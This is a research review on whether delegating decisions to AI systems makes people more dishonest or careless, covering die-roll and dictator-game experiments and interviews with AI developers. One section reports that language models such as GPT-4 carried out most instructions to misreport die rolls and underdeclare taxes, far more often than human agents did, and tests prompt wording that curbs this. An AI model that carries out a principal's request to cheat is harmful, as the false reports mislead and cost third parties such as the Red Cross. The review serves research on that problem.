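Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a version of the die-roll task in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls on a computer screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. People tend to be more honest when the rolls appear on a screen than when they roll a die in private.

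The first experiment had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and some wrote rules for which number a machine should report for each face of the die. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on. One set was honest, one exaggerated some of the rolls, and one was all sixes. The rest set the machine's goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 participants, was the same except that people who had a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them used the machine, and the table counts only those.

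| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest participants | 95% range, first experiment | 95% range, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A machine following written rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A machine trained on chosen data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A machine with a goal set by dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

People were about as dishonest when they had to use the machine as when they chose to, so the dishonesty probably was not just due to cheats choosing the machine. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to use it when they could give it vague instructions, but about half used it whichever method of instruction was offered. Many participants used a vague way to cheat when they had one, but they apparently did not seek it out.

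Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Vagueness can't explain this part of the drop, because someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one states the lie as explicitly as someone who types in the six. Perhaps giving a single instruction feels less like lying than making ten false reports, or perhaps people treated the rules as a puzzle to solve for the highest payoff. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

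Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so participants who turned it at random would have landed there 14% of the time, close to the 15% who did. But people did not choose at random, since between a third and a half of those who cheated turned the dial all the way to profit. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what chance would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. Still, some participants who chose a position in between may have thought they were balancing two reasonable aims rather than deciding how much to lie.

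Developers who set goals may go wrong in the same way. The engineer with the invoice agent would never write a rule telling it to pay invoices that look forged, but she might well tell it to clear as many invoices as possible without bothering the client, which could have much the same effect.

After the task, participants rated how guilty and how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues could not clearly interpret these and similar ratings in any of their four main studies. So although honesty was about 80 percentage points lower with the dial than with self-reporting, there is no clear sign that participants felt less responsible.

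### Written instructions to people and to machines

The experiments with rules, training data and dials compare using a machine with acting alone. To compare machines with human intermediaries, Köbis and colleagues had participants give instructions in ordinary language, which works for both. In random order, 390 participants each reported ten die rolls themselves, wrote instructions for another person and wrote instructions for a chatbot. They later said which numbers they had wanted reported.

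Participants reported asking for some cheating in about 25% of their instructions, roughly as often as people who wrote explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people (p = 0.12). Independent raters who did not know whether an instruction was for a machine or a person also found no difference, but they classified 40% of the instructions as requests to cheat. The raters may have been too suspicious, or some participants may have hinted at cheating and later denied meaning it.

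A further experiment used a tax game with 695 participants, who earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. Here participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. The difference is statistically significant but small, and neither human raters nor a language model could detect it in the instructions. Köbis and colleagues point out that a loss of two percentage points could still matter to a tax authority that collects from millions of people.

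These results give little support to the idea that delegating to a machine eases people's consciences more than delegating to a human assistant. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the experiments, Zoe Rahwan attributes the cheating to "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". When people could word their instructions freely, a human agent provided almost as much of that distance. Machines differ in that people can instruct them in ways they would rarely use with a person, such as supplying a set of examples or turning a dial.

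Developers also choose among existing models. In a supplementary study, participants picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, just as principals in a study by Hamman and colleagues preferred stingy ones. Participants in the supplementary study were also more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

### Why the dial made such a difference

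Köbis and colleagues favour deniability, a kind of moral wiggle room, as an explanation. The dial let people have the money without putting the lie into words. They had a fair idea of what the machine would do. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would report after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were right.

Another possibility is that participants took the dial as permission to cheat. A researcher who offers a setting marked "maximize profit" appears to consider it a legitimate choice. The researchers got similar results with new labels, "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels still present profit as an acceptable goal. The written instructions are better evidence. Before writing them, every participant watched examples of honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating, so all of them knew cheating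 was an option, but only about a quarter asked for it. Permission alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and having to write the request seems to have held people back.

Even if the dial worked partly as permission to cheat, the result would still be relevant to developers. An engineer whose manager judges her by the share of invoices processed without human help gets much the same signal. A better test would have some people set a dial for their own reports and others set the same dial for a machine. If both groups cheated equally, the cheating would be due to the dial rather than the machine.

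The stakes were also small, since cheating could earn at most an extra 25 cents. This can't by itself explain the differences between the conditions, because the 95% who reported honestly could have earned the same 25 cents. But it does affect how far the result extends. Most people wouldn't lie for 25 cents when they reported the rolls themselves, while many who used the dial cheated for that amount or less. Nobody knows whether they would also have cheated if it had cost someone $5,000.

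Only the researchers lost money in the die-roll task, so the harm *H* in the engineer's rule was close to zero, and a weaker sense of responsibility for harm can't have made much difference. The dial instead weakened an aversion to lying, which the rule leaves out. The victim in the tax game was the Red Cross, which participants said they strongly supported, yet 22% of the instructions still asked for cheating. But participants in that game only wrote instructions. Köbis and colleagues did not combine the dial with a victim, which would have most closely matched a developer setting a goal for a system that can hurt people.

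### Agents that could have refused

Human and AI agents then carried out the written instructions. The human agents complied with only 42% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, even though they earned a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, complied with 93%. In the tax game, the human agents complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied with most such requests in both tasks. Developers released all these models by 2024 and have long since replaced them, so the percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

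A human intermediary who refuses a harmful instruction prevents some of the harm, whatever the principal feels. If a developer replaces that person with a machine that complies more often, more harm occurs even though she is no more callous than before. Köbis and colleagues add that easy delegation may raise total harm because people delegate more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, also predicts more dishonest behavior as artificial delegates spread, partly because their designers build them to please users. An increase in harm after automation would therefore not be evidence that anyone felt less responsible.

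Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages. The first said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, the second said that inaccurate reports of the die rolls are dishonest, and the third forbade such reports under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer writes and the user doesn't see) or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the three messages. The three newer models became mostly honest only when the ban came at the end of the user's message.

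These results suggest that a general appeal to good conduct in the engineer's system prompts may do little. A ban on specific conduct did more, but to write one she has to think about how her agent could do harm and put it into words. A developer who keeps her instructions vague for her own comfort may therefore end up with a less safe agent.

### Training a machine alone or with others

Most developers shape an agent's behavior largely through training data rather than writing it by hand, and hundreds of people may have contributed to that data. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested whether people behave worse when their choices are only a small part of the training data.

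Students in Frankfurt played 30 dictator games online. In each game, the dictator chose between two ways to divide points with the same recipient. A random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of a set of simple decision trees, then learned from these choices and made a 31st choice by itself. One of the 30 choices, picked at random, determined half of the pay, and the algorithm's choice determined the other half. The participants knew all this from the start.

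The table covers the games in which the dictator did better with one option and the recipient did better with the other.

| Who trained the algorithm | Whose pay it decided | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | The dictator and recipient | 34 | 66% |
| The dictator and 99 earlier dictators | The dictator and recipient | 29 | 80% |
| The dictator and one earlier dictator | Both dictators and both recipients | 34 | 80% |
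| The dictator alone | Two strangers | 30 | 69% |

Dictators were more selfish when 99 others also trained the algorithm (p = 0.02). But in that condition, each dictator lost almost all her influence over both the recipient's later pay and her own, so she might have taken more in the first 30 games to make up for that loss, without feeling any less responsible.

The version with strangers was designed to separate these explanations. The dictator's choices trained an algorithm that decided the pay of two strangers, while an algorithm trained by someone else decided her own later pay. She had no financial reason to care what her algorithm learned, but she alone determined how it would treat the strangers. If losing influence over their own pay made dictators selfish, this group should have been about as selfish as the group with 99 other trainers. It chose selfishly 69% of the time, compared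 with 80% in the other group, a difference with roughly p = 0.04 based on the published standard errors.

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that responsibility mattered and the financial incentive did not, but the second conclusion is less secure. The observed difference was between 66% and 69%, but with about 30 dictators in each version, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points in one direction to 15 in the other. The experiment therefore can't rule out a financial effect as large as the effect of having other trainers.

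There is another reason to think that incentives don't fully explain the result. In the first version, a selfish choice gives the dictator more points now and probably more later, and leaves the recipient with fewer points both times. When 99 others help to train the algorithm, the later gain and the later loss both nearly disappear. The dictator still faces the same immediate trade between her points and the recipient's, so someone with a fixed concern for others should choose the same way in both versions. The dictators also had just as much direct power over the recipient in the first 30 games as before. As with the pairs of dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, having less influence on the outcome doesn't justify the extra selfishness, though it may have served as an excuse.

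Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators gave to the recipient's points. Suppose a dictator who is better off than the recipient tries to maximise

(1 − *b*) × her own points + *b* × the recipient's points

A dictator will give up one point if the recipient gains more than (1 − *b*)/*b*. The estimate of *b* was 0.39 when the dictator trained the algorithm alone, so she would give up a point if the recipient gained more than about 1.5. The estimate fell to 0.25 when 99 others trained it too, so the recipient had to gain more than about 3. When she trained an algorithm for strangers, *b* was 0.38.

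In the engineer's rule, a dollar of harm to others counts for *w* · *r* of her own dollars. The equivalent here is *b*/(1 − *b*), which fell from 0.65 to 0.34. If concern for others (*w*) stayed the same, felt responsibility (*r*) must have fallen by about half. In the example, the engineer released the agent untested when she felt half responsible. This is a much larger change than the 16-point drop in the ratings of Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators. But the estimates are imprecise, and the experiment can't separate a lower *r* from a lower *w*, because nobody asked the dictators how responsible they felt. *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), the published article, reports the same main finding and also infers the diminished sense of responsibility from the choices. The percentages and estimates here come from the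 2022 working paper.

Having one other trainer affected dictators' behavior about as much as having 99. The presence of anyone else seems to have been enough to reduce their care, whether they supplied half of the training data or a hundredth. The comparison is imperfect because the algorithm with two trainers also affected a second pair of people. Still, it suggests that an engineer who builds on another company's model could feel much of the effect, even though only two parties are involved.

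Every version of this experiment used the same kind of algorithm, so it tests the effect of sharing responsibility with other people. It can't show whether training a machine makes people more or less selfish than acting without one. A hundred people writing examples for a human trainee might become careless in the same way. The experiment adds to the work on bystanders and on Falk and colleagues' mice by showing that the effect of sharing responsibility can extend to training data, which a developer may then use for millions of decisions.

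### Knowing who will be affected

People who lose sight of their influence may not become more careful when reminded of it. In a companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) told some dictators that their choices would also train an algorithm that decided the pay of future participants. This did not make the dictators fairer, and neither did giving them a share of what those future participants earned.

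Dictators chose the fairer option more often when the researchers added a risk to that shared interest. Today's dictator now had a 50% chance of receiving the recipient's payoff from the algorithm's decision for the future pair, so she had to consider how a selfish algorithm would treat the recipient. The increase extended to some cases where the fairer option reduced the dictator's immediate pay, and Klockmann and colleagues argue that it was too large for self-interest alone to explain.

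The engineer's rule assumes that her concern grows with the amount of harm. Here the number of people affected doubled and behavior did not change, which gives limited reason to doubt that assumption. A selfish algorithm harms the future recipient but benefits the future dictator, so the net harm grew by less than the doubling might suggest. Showing the engineer a slide about affected customers may therefore achieve little. A company might do better to route her own household bills through the agent for a month before release.

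### When a machine makes people more cooperative

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found that people who programmed a machine in advance cooperated more than people who acted for themselves. Their main example was a self-driving car whose owner could favour her own comfort or the common good. They argue that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals.

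Fernández Domingos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022). In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group pay into a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, they will probably all lose what they have left. Groups cooperated more when artificial agents played for their members. An agent that follows its program can't stop paying midway out of fear, or out of spite toward a member who paid too little.

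These findings count strongly against any general claim that acting through machines makes people selfish. But they are compatible with the die-roll results, because the tasks reward different behavior. In a collective dilemma, cooperating partly serves a player's own long-term interest, since she loses her money too if the group fails, and planning ahead helps her see this. In the die-roll task and the dictator game, cheating or taking more always pays, and planning ahead gives a participant more time to notice that.

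The experiments also start from different baselines. Many people fail to cooperate in social dilemmas when they act for themselves, so delegating to a machine can increase cooperation. But 95% of people who reported their own die rolls were honest, so that experiment could detect harm from delegation but not much benefit.

It also matters whether the machine acts for a person or is the other party. The collective-risk study cites a survey of more than 90 experiments, in which people tended to be more selfish when some of the other players were computers. It also cites work by Cohn and colleagues, whose participants cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human. A developer's agent acts for her, and the other party is usually human. These findings therefore apply more to a fraudster who sends forged invoices to an agent than to the engineer who built it.

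### Handing over the whole decision

People can also leave a moral decision to a machine without telling it what to do. Most participants in Gogoll and Uhl's 2018 experiment did not choose the algorithm, which suggests that many people would not use a machine to avoid responsibility.

More recent and much larger experiments found the reverse. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, had participants choose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and the researchers carried it out for one participant in ten. Some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Among 800 participants, mostly students, 17% of those offered the AI handed the decision over, compared with 7% of those offered a person. In samples from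 Germany and the United States with more than 4,800 participants, the figures were 28% and 18%. The spread of capable chatbots since 2018 may explain part of the reversal.

People who delegated to an AI apparently did so more for its competence than to escape responsibility, which was the more common reason for choosing a human delegate. In the student sample, 44% of those who used the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who chose a human, 4% expected a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility.

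Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in AI's moral competence is partly an excuse. In the larger samples, some participants made a real choice and others an imaginary one. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 on a five-point scale when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Among those who could delegate to a person, the rating of AI was 2.47 in both cases. Making the choice real also raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30% and lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%. These results fit a self-serving belief, but the differences are small, and people may also think harder about what an AI can do when the choice is real.

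Participants also rated how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how much moral obligation they felt. On a combined five-point scale, those who delegated scored about 0.8 points lower than those who kept the decision, and this gap was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI rather than a person. Hüholt and Szech take this to suggest that AI is especially good at relieving people of responsibility. But the gap was larger partly because people who kept the decision scored 0.16 points higher when the alternative was an AI. Among those who delegated, the regression implies that scores were only about 0.08 points lower with an AI than with a person. People who dislike responsibility may have been more likely to delegate, so the ratings don't show that delegating changed how anyone felt.

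For the engineer, the finding about competence probably matters more than the one about responsibility. If her bonus depends on releasing her agent, she could sincerely feel responsible for the payments it makes and still release it too early because she overestimates its competence.

In the donation experiment, people gained only peace of mind by delegating. Tontrup and Sprigman, who offered dictators the help of ChatGPT, added a conflict of interest. The AI only carried out the transfer, by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same procedure without seeming to act for itself. The comparison is useful because both conditions put a machine between the dictator and the recipient, but only the AI looks like an agent. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people can shift responsibility to an AI because they see it as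 an agent, though their evidence linking blame to use of the AI is only a correlation. The Zurich experiments found a similar difference in blame between a person and a die.

### Which tasks make people worse

The conflicting results are easier to explain by task than by type of machine. People behaved worse when acting through a machine if they kept the gains while others bore the losses, especially if they could get what they wanted without stating it explicitly. They also behaved worse when someone else had helped train the machine. They behaved better when planning ahead served their own long-term interest, or when they might themselves be subject to the machine's decisions.

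By these criteria, much about the engineer's position is unfavourable. She gives her agent goals and examples more often than exact rules. She built it on another company's model, and the forged invoices will arrive in someone else's inbox. Her long-term interest partly counters this, since a firm whose agent pays thieves will lose customers. That may matter more to her if she owns shares in the company than if she plans to leave after her bonus.

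The engineer also has a better motive than the participants who turned the dial to profit. They earned more because the machine misreported die rolls, whereas she earns nothing when her agent pays a forged invoice and would much prefer that it didn't. She is tempted to save time on checking whether it will. The die-roll experiments are therefore better evidence about a developer who wants her system to mislead people, such as one building a sales agent that exaggerates what a product can do, than about one who releases a well-meant system too early.

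None of these experiments let participants pay to test a machine before it acted. An experiment closer to developers' work would have some participants build a machine and others hire a person with the same error rate. Both the machine and the person would sometimes take money from a stranger, and participants could pay for trial runs beforehand. If those with a machine bought fewer trials and said they felt less responsible, that would connect the feeling to a choice about safety.

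## Studies of people who build AI systems

Most of the experiments so far used students or online volunteers. Researchers have also interviewed people who build AI systems for a living, and a few have run experiments with them. Interviews can't isolate the effect of an intermediary, because every developer has a machine between herself and the public, so there is no comparison group. But they can show how developers explain harm to themselves and what happens when one of them worries about it.

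### "Not in my AI"

For *Not in my AI* (2022), Nichol, Halley and colleagues interviewed 40 people in the United States who worked on predictive software for health care, such as programs that flag patients who may have a particular condition. The interviews, held in 2019 and 2020, lasted about an hour each. Most participants worked for software companies, and 16 were senior managers. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation but not directly about responsibility, so participants were under less pressure to say they felt responsible. But participants who never mentioned responsibility may just not have thought to mention it.

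Many participants recognised that their software could harm patients, for example through bias or wrong predictions. Some then played down the harm or their own part in it. Nichol and colleagues sorted these statements into eight types. The first four in the table minimise the risk, and the last four minimise the developer's responsibility. ("ML" stands for machine learning.)

| Type | The claim | An example, in paraphrase |
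|---|---|---|
| No difference | Health care is no riskier than other fields | Identity theft can ruin your life far more easily than leaked medical details |
| Status quo is worse | Medicine without the software is more dangerous | A person deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer |
| Risks justified by benefits | The technology does enough good to be worth the harm | ML has penalised minorities, but it has so much to offer medicine |
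| Not in my AI | The harm comes from other kinds of AI | Bias may matter for devices, but not much for software that advises clinicians |
| ML doesn't make decisions | The clinician decides | The software only points, like a dog in a cartoon |
| Off-label use | Users cause the harm | It depends on the users' motives, and we intend the software for good |
| Not my job | Someone else has the role or the expertise | I'm not a health economist, so I haven't tried to optimise for that |
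| Regulation prevents harms | The law takes care of it | We raised the problem, but federal law already forbids that |

Several of these statements resemble the forms of moral disengagement that Bandura described. But a statement can excuse the speaker and still be true. Clinicians often do make the final decision, and a doctor's hunch can be worse than a statistical prediction. Readers can't tell from a transcript whether a developer feels less responsible because she believes the clinician decides, or says the clinician decides because she wants to feel less responsible. Nichol and colleagues therefore claim only that the statements are similar to rationales recorded in other fields, not that moral disengagement was at work in the people they interviewed.

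The engineer with the invoice agent would find some of these statements harder to make, because her software pays invoices itself instead of leaving the decision to the client. When an agent removes the clinician, or whoever else used to make the final decision, developers lose one of their better excuses. The engineer could still blame clients who gave the agent too much access, or assume that banking law takes care of fraud.

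Other participants connected their design choices directly to patients. One, discussing software that approves or rejects insurance claims, said that data scientists choose how to trade one kind of error against another, and that their colleagues don't really understand the choice. This participant thought making that choice gave data scientists "tremendous powers" and would rather set the software to pay claims than to deny them. Of the 40 participants, 70% made at least one statement showing some moral engagement. Most of these statements showed only that the speaker was aware of a moral issue, and fewer showed the speaker accepting responsibility for it.

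Hardly anyone made both engaged and disengaged statements. If 28 people were engaged and the groups barely overlapped, roughly a dozen people made nearly all the disengaged statements. That would mean developers differ a great deal, much as people varied widely in how they divided the blame for a bad loan between themselves and an AI. But an hour of conversation may not be enough to classify anyone. For example, the participant who found federal law reassuring also said they probably wouldn't work for the company if its products didn't benefit patients. Nichol and colleagues don't know what distinguishes the two groups.

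Few of the engaged participants described doing anything to prevent harm. One who did had steered a team they were advising on predictive models away from predicting costs. Costs are easy to measure, but this participant thought models based on them could produce irrelevant or even harmful predictions. Nichol and colleagues suggest that others may not have acted because they didn't know how or felt they had no say. Some participants worried about what insurers might do with their software but saw no way to stop it, and one said "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do."

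### Responsibility in a supply chain

Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Guidelines for responsible AI ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm, but the participants often thought that they had neither the power nor the knowledge to do this, or that it was not their responsibility. Some believed that the work belonged to the previous or next person in the supply chain of organisations that build a system together.

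Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, traces this disavowal to modularity, the practice of building software from standard components. A programmer needs to know how to use a component but not how it works inside. This makes large systems possible, because nobody has to understand every part. It also means that an engineer who downloads a trained model may not know whether its training data were biased, while the people who trained it may not know how it will be used. Widder argues that splitting up this knowledge makes it harder for anyone to feel responsible.

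In the diffusion that Darley and Latané studied, every student heard the seizure and could have reported it. In a supply chain, however, each person may know only part of what they would need to know to see the danger. The company that trained the invoice agent's language model knows how easily hidden instructions can mislead it, but not that an engineer unaware of this weakness has connected the model to a bank account. Both could be conscientious and still not test the combination. Telling either of them to feel more responsible wouldn't supply the missing information, although it might prompt them to ask for it.

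Widder suggests two remedies that keep the supply chain as it is. One is to specify who has to do each ethical task, and the other is to strengthen the connections between components so that people can combine what they know. In the engineer's case, the model's developer could tell her which attacks it had tested, and she could test the rest. He also considers abandoning modular supply chains altogether.

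The supply chain does not explain every gap in an engineer's knowledge. An engineer who never asks her supplier about hidden instructions may be avoiding the answer, like the dictator-game players who did not click the free button. Widder and Nafus also found that status played a part, since organisations left some of the checking to low-status staff. People who prefer the prestigious work of building systems have a motive to think that someone else is checking them.

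### "Just a prototype"

Developers can also put off responsibility until a later stage of the same project. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, interviewed eight people who worked on three health-care projects in Finland. The participants felt most responsible for fixing bugs, keeping to the schedule and delivering good software. When the interviewers raised ethical problems, several answered that they were only building a prototype. One said the prototype raised no issues of responsibility because it was an experiment to show that such a thing was possible.

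All three teams were testing their prototypes with real customers. One was developing speech-recognition software to help diagnose memory illnesses, and people could take its test unsupervised. The team thought it was enough to stress that the software only advised doctors. A participant from another project, which used statistics to detect social marginalisation, admitted that errors could misdirect public money but said "no one is going to die because of it."

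None of the teams had a plan for unexpected behavior after release. Participants could name ways their software might hurt people, but they seemed to think of them only when asked, which is different from suppressing a worry. Most were junior staff in small teams with little time, and considering such harms wasn't part of anyone's job. Vakkuri and colleagues partly blame a lack of practical methods, noting that the same developers dealt systematically with ordinary software errors, for which they had established tools.

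Early work can fairly be called a "prototype", and testing every experiment as if it were a finished product would be wasteful. But developers can keep using the label as an excuse after the work is no longer a prototype. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that prototypes influence the products that follow and that some early design choices are hard to reverse. If the engineer releases her agent as an early-access beta, it can pay a forged invoice just as easily as a finished product could.

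### How developers picture what they build

Developers who think about distant consequences don't all do so in the same way. *Bright and Dark Imagining*, by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues, draws on 69 interviews conducted in 2018 and 2019, 64 with people who created AI systems and five with executives. None of the organisations had established practices for dealing with the consequences of their AI, so these people had to decide for themselves what to worry about.

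The developers' attitudes depended partly on what had surprised them at work. One developer's chess program made a move he hadn't thought it could make. Another's model was built to predict whether drugs would bind, but unexpectedly also sorted them into groups. Surprises like these delighted people and made AI seem almost magical. Developers who saw it this way tended to imagine great benefits. They placed the harms in the distant future or attributed them to malicious users, and thought lawmakers or ethicists should deal with them. Hagtvedt and colleagues call this "bright imagining", and it was the main tendency of about half the developers. These people still had principles, such as refusing military work or wanting an off switch, but kept them separate from the design.

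Other surprises came from outside the technical work. A developer of a health-care robot saw fear in people's eyes during its first test, and began to care more about its ease of use than its accuracy. Another discovered that his image-recognition software was miscounting pedestrians and bicycles, and wondered how it would handle a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair. After experiences like these, people tended to imagine specific harms, to study how their systems worked until they no longer seemed magical, and to regard the harms as their own responsibility. About 30% mainly showed this pattern of "dark imagining", though most people showed some of both patterns.

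The people who took on this responsibility also described building limits into their designs. One developer didn't want his game-design program to replace human artists. He made it depend on an artist who might take a week to email work back, so it couldn't produce hundreds of games in a day. Giving up speed to protect artists' jobs is close to what this report calls a safety choice.

These are the developers' own accounts, and they don't establish that feeling responsible caused the change in design. People who already care about users may be more likely to go and meet them. Hagtvedt and colleagues also say their interviews can't show which attitude does more to reduce harm. Someone who campaigns for good regulation could prevent more harm than someone who adds a delay to one program.

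Still, the pattern fits the laboratory finding that a robot, but not a mechanical pump, reduced the control people felt. Developers who saw their own software as magic also tended to leave responsibility for it to others. If the same holds for the invoice agent, its cleverness may make its engineer feel less responsible for it. She will see it solve puzzling invoices almost every day, but she will learn how a forged invoice harms a small business only if she meets someone who has paid one.

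### Feeling responsible without the means to act

A developer may fail to prevent harm because she doesn't feel responsible or because she can't do much about it. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people who worked on medical AI at American universities. The participants worried about biased data, patients' privacy and the pressure to commercialise. But some had learned about these problems only from journal reviewers, and one said they had too little training to tell whether they were making mistakes. Another complained that people expected researchers to think about ethics without giving them tools or training.

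Most of these participants felt responsible, and even thought they carried too much of the responsibility. They wanted help from ethics experts, review boards and other institutions. One participant, however, admitted to concentrating on accuracy rather than ethics. All 13 worked at universities, and more than half were students or research assistants, so they may have had more time to worry, and less authority, than engineers at a company.

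*Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies of developers. It argues that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions, but that they lack a strong professional community to scrutinise their choices and often work in places where it is hard to act on their values. It also argues that the marketplace has unjustifiably sidelined them as moral agents.

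Some developers, however, do have the power to intervene. In 2022, an interviewer asked developers from several countries whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system to investigate a possible harm. Of the 37 who answered, 17 said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and 7 said they had no such authority. Asked whether developers should have it, 16 said yes, while 18 thought they should only be able to raise the problem. Some of the 18 had good reasons, because withdrawing a system that people rely on can also cause harm. A developer who leaves the decision to a manager may therefore not be avoiding responsibility.

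Other interviewees had power but didn't always notice it. They decided which data to discard, what the system should optimise and how much safety to trade for fairness, but often regarded these as purely technical choices. As a result, they might sincerely say that ethics was somebody else's job while making ethical decisions every day.

The rule for the engineer's choice shows why conduct alone can't reveal whether she doesn't feel responsible or isn't able to prevent the harm. Suppose she feels fully responsible but only knows how to write tests that would prevent half of the expected loss. *H*, the harm that testing would prevent, falls from $20,000 to $10,000. Her concern for it is then worth $2,500. Adding the $500 in expected sanctions gives $3,000, which is less than the $4,000 she gains by releasing now. She skips the tests, just as she did when she could prevent the whole loss but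 felt only half responsible. If her manager has also fixed the launch date, she could lose more than a bonus by insisting on a delay, which raises *g* as well.

The remedies are different too. An engineer who doesn't know how to look for hidden instructions needs training or a specialist colleague, and reminding her of her duty would only make her feel worse. An engineer who knows how but doesn't bother needs a reason to care, or a rule that requires testing for hidden instructions.

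### When an AI writes the code

Developers now delegate parts of their own work to AI systems, which adds another intermediary. If the engineer has an AI system write the code that limits what her agent can pay, she becomes the principal of a second agent and must decide how thoroughly to check its work. The interviews above don't measure how responsible programmers feel for code that an AI system wrote. They also mostly concern software that predicts or recommends, so applying their findings to people who build agents requires some guesswork.

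The Finnish projects offer an indirect comparison. Vakkuri and colleagues found that two of the teams didn't fully understand the AI components they had built on, which came from other suppliers. The third team used algorithms it knew thoroughly and believed it could explain the system's results. An engineer who accepts AI-written code she hasn't read is in a similar position to the first two teams, even though the code belongs to her own product. Unlike them, she can read every line and ask the AI to explain it, so she can more easily fix her lack of understanding and has less excuse for it.

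Some focus group participants already worried about colleagues who used tools such as ChatGPT to skip steps in their research. Fantus and colleagues report that this concern was mainly about fabricated or automatically written material, not software. But people who use these tools to write software face a similar temptation, because the output looks finished and they have to find the motivation to check it.

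Laboratory findings suggest different answers about how responsible a developer would feel for an AI's bug. Going by the loan studies, she would feel more responsible for it than for a human colleague's bug. But she may feel less responsible if the AI presents a single finished solution and she merely approves it, like the drone overseers who had only one option. How responsible she feels could therefore depend on how her tools present the work and whether she has time to reject it.

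### Telling programmers that they are responsible

If developers skip safety work because they don't feel responsible, making them feel more responsible should help. In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) tested part of this idea with 263 programmers in the United States. Each read one of two short texts about bias in AI. One claimed that experts see a programmer's role as mainly technical, that other people should deal with bias, and that autonomous systems will eventually bear responsibility. The other claimed that experts see the role as ethical too, that programmers share responsibility for bias, and that machines can't be responsible because people design them.

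The programmers then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how responsible they felt and how strongly they intended to correct bias. Those who had read that programmers were responsible rated their own responsibility higher (5.57, compared with 4.80) and reported stronger intentions to correct bias. The researchers also split the programmers in half by how strongly they opposed inequality between social groups.

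| Programmers | Intention after reading that they were not responsible | Intention after reading that they were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| Less opposed to inequality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| More opposed to inequality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The whole difference came from the half who were less opposed to inequality. The others intended to correct bias whichever text they had read. This suggests that appeals to responsibility work best on people who don't already care about the harm. The dividing line was 2.5 on a seven-point scale, though, so the less opposed half included many people who still mildly opposed inequality.

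No participants read a neutral text, so the experiment can't show whether one text raised their intention to prevent harm or the other lowered it. A lowering effect may matter more for AI agents, because programmers often hear that AI systems are autonomous but rarely hear about moral duty from their companies. If hearing that AI systems are autonomous weakens programmers' intention to prevent harm, the way people talk about agents could affect how carefully developers build them. However, each text made several claims at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that message.

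The study by Román Almánzar and colleagues also recorded programmers' answers within minutes of their reading what experts supposedly thought they should do. Some may have repeated the message to be agreeable, and they did not have to act on the intentions they stated. A better test would have given them a biased program and let them choose between fixing it and finishing early. The text about responsibility also led them to rate programmers as more capable of correcting bias (5.18, compared with 4.66), so it may have changed how capable they felt as well as how responsible. When the researchers analysed both together, felt responsibility strongly predicted intentions, but perceived capability did not. However, the questions about responsibility and intentions were quite similar, so a strong link between the answers is not surprising.

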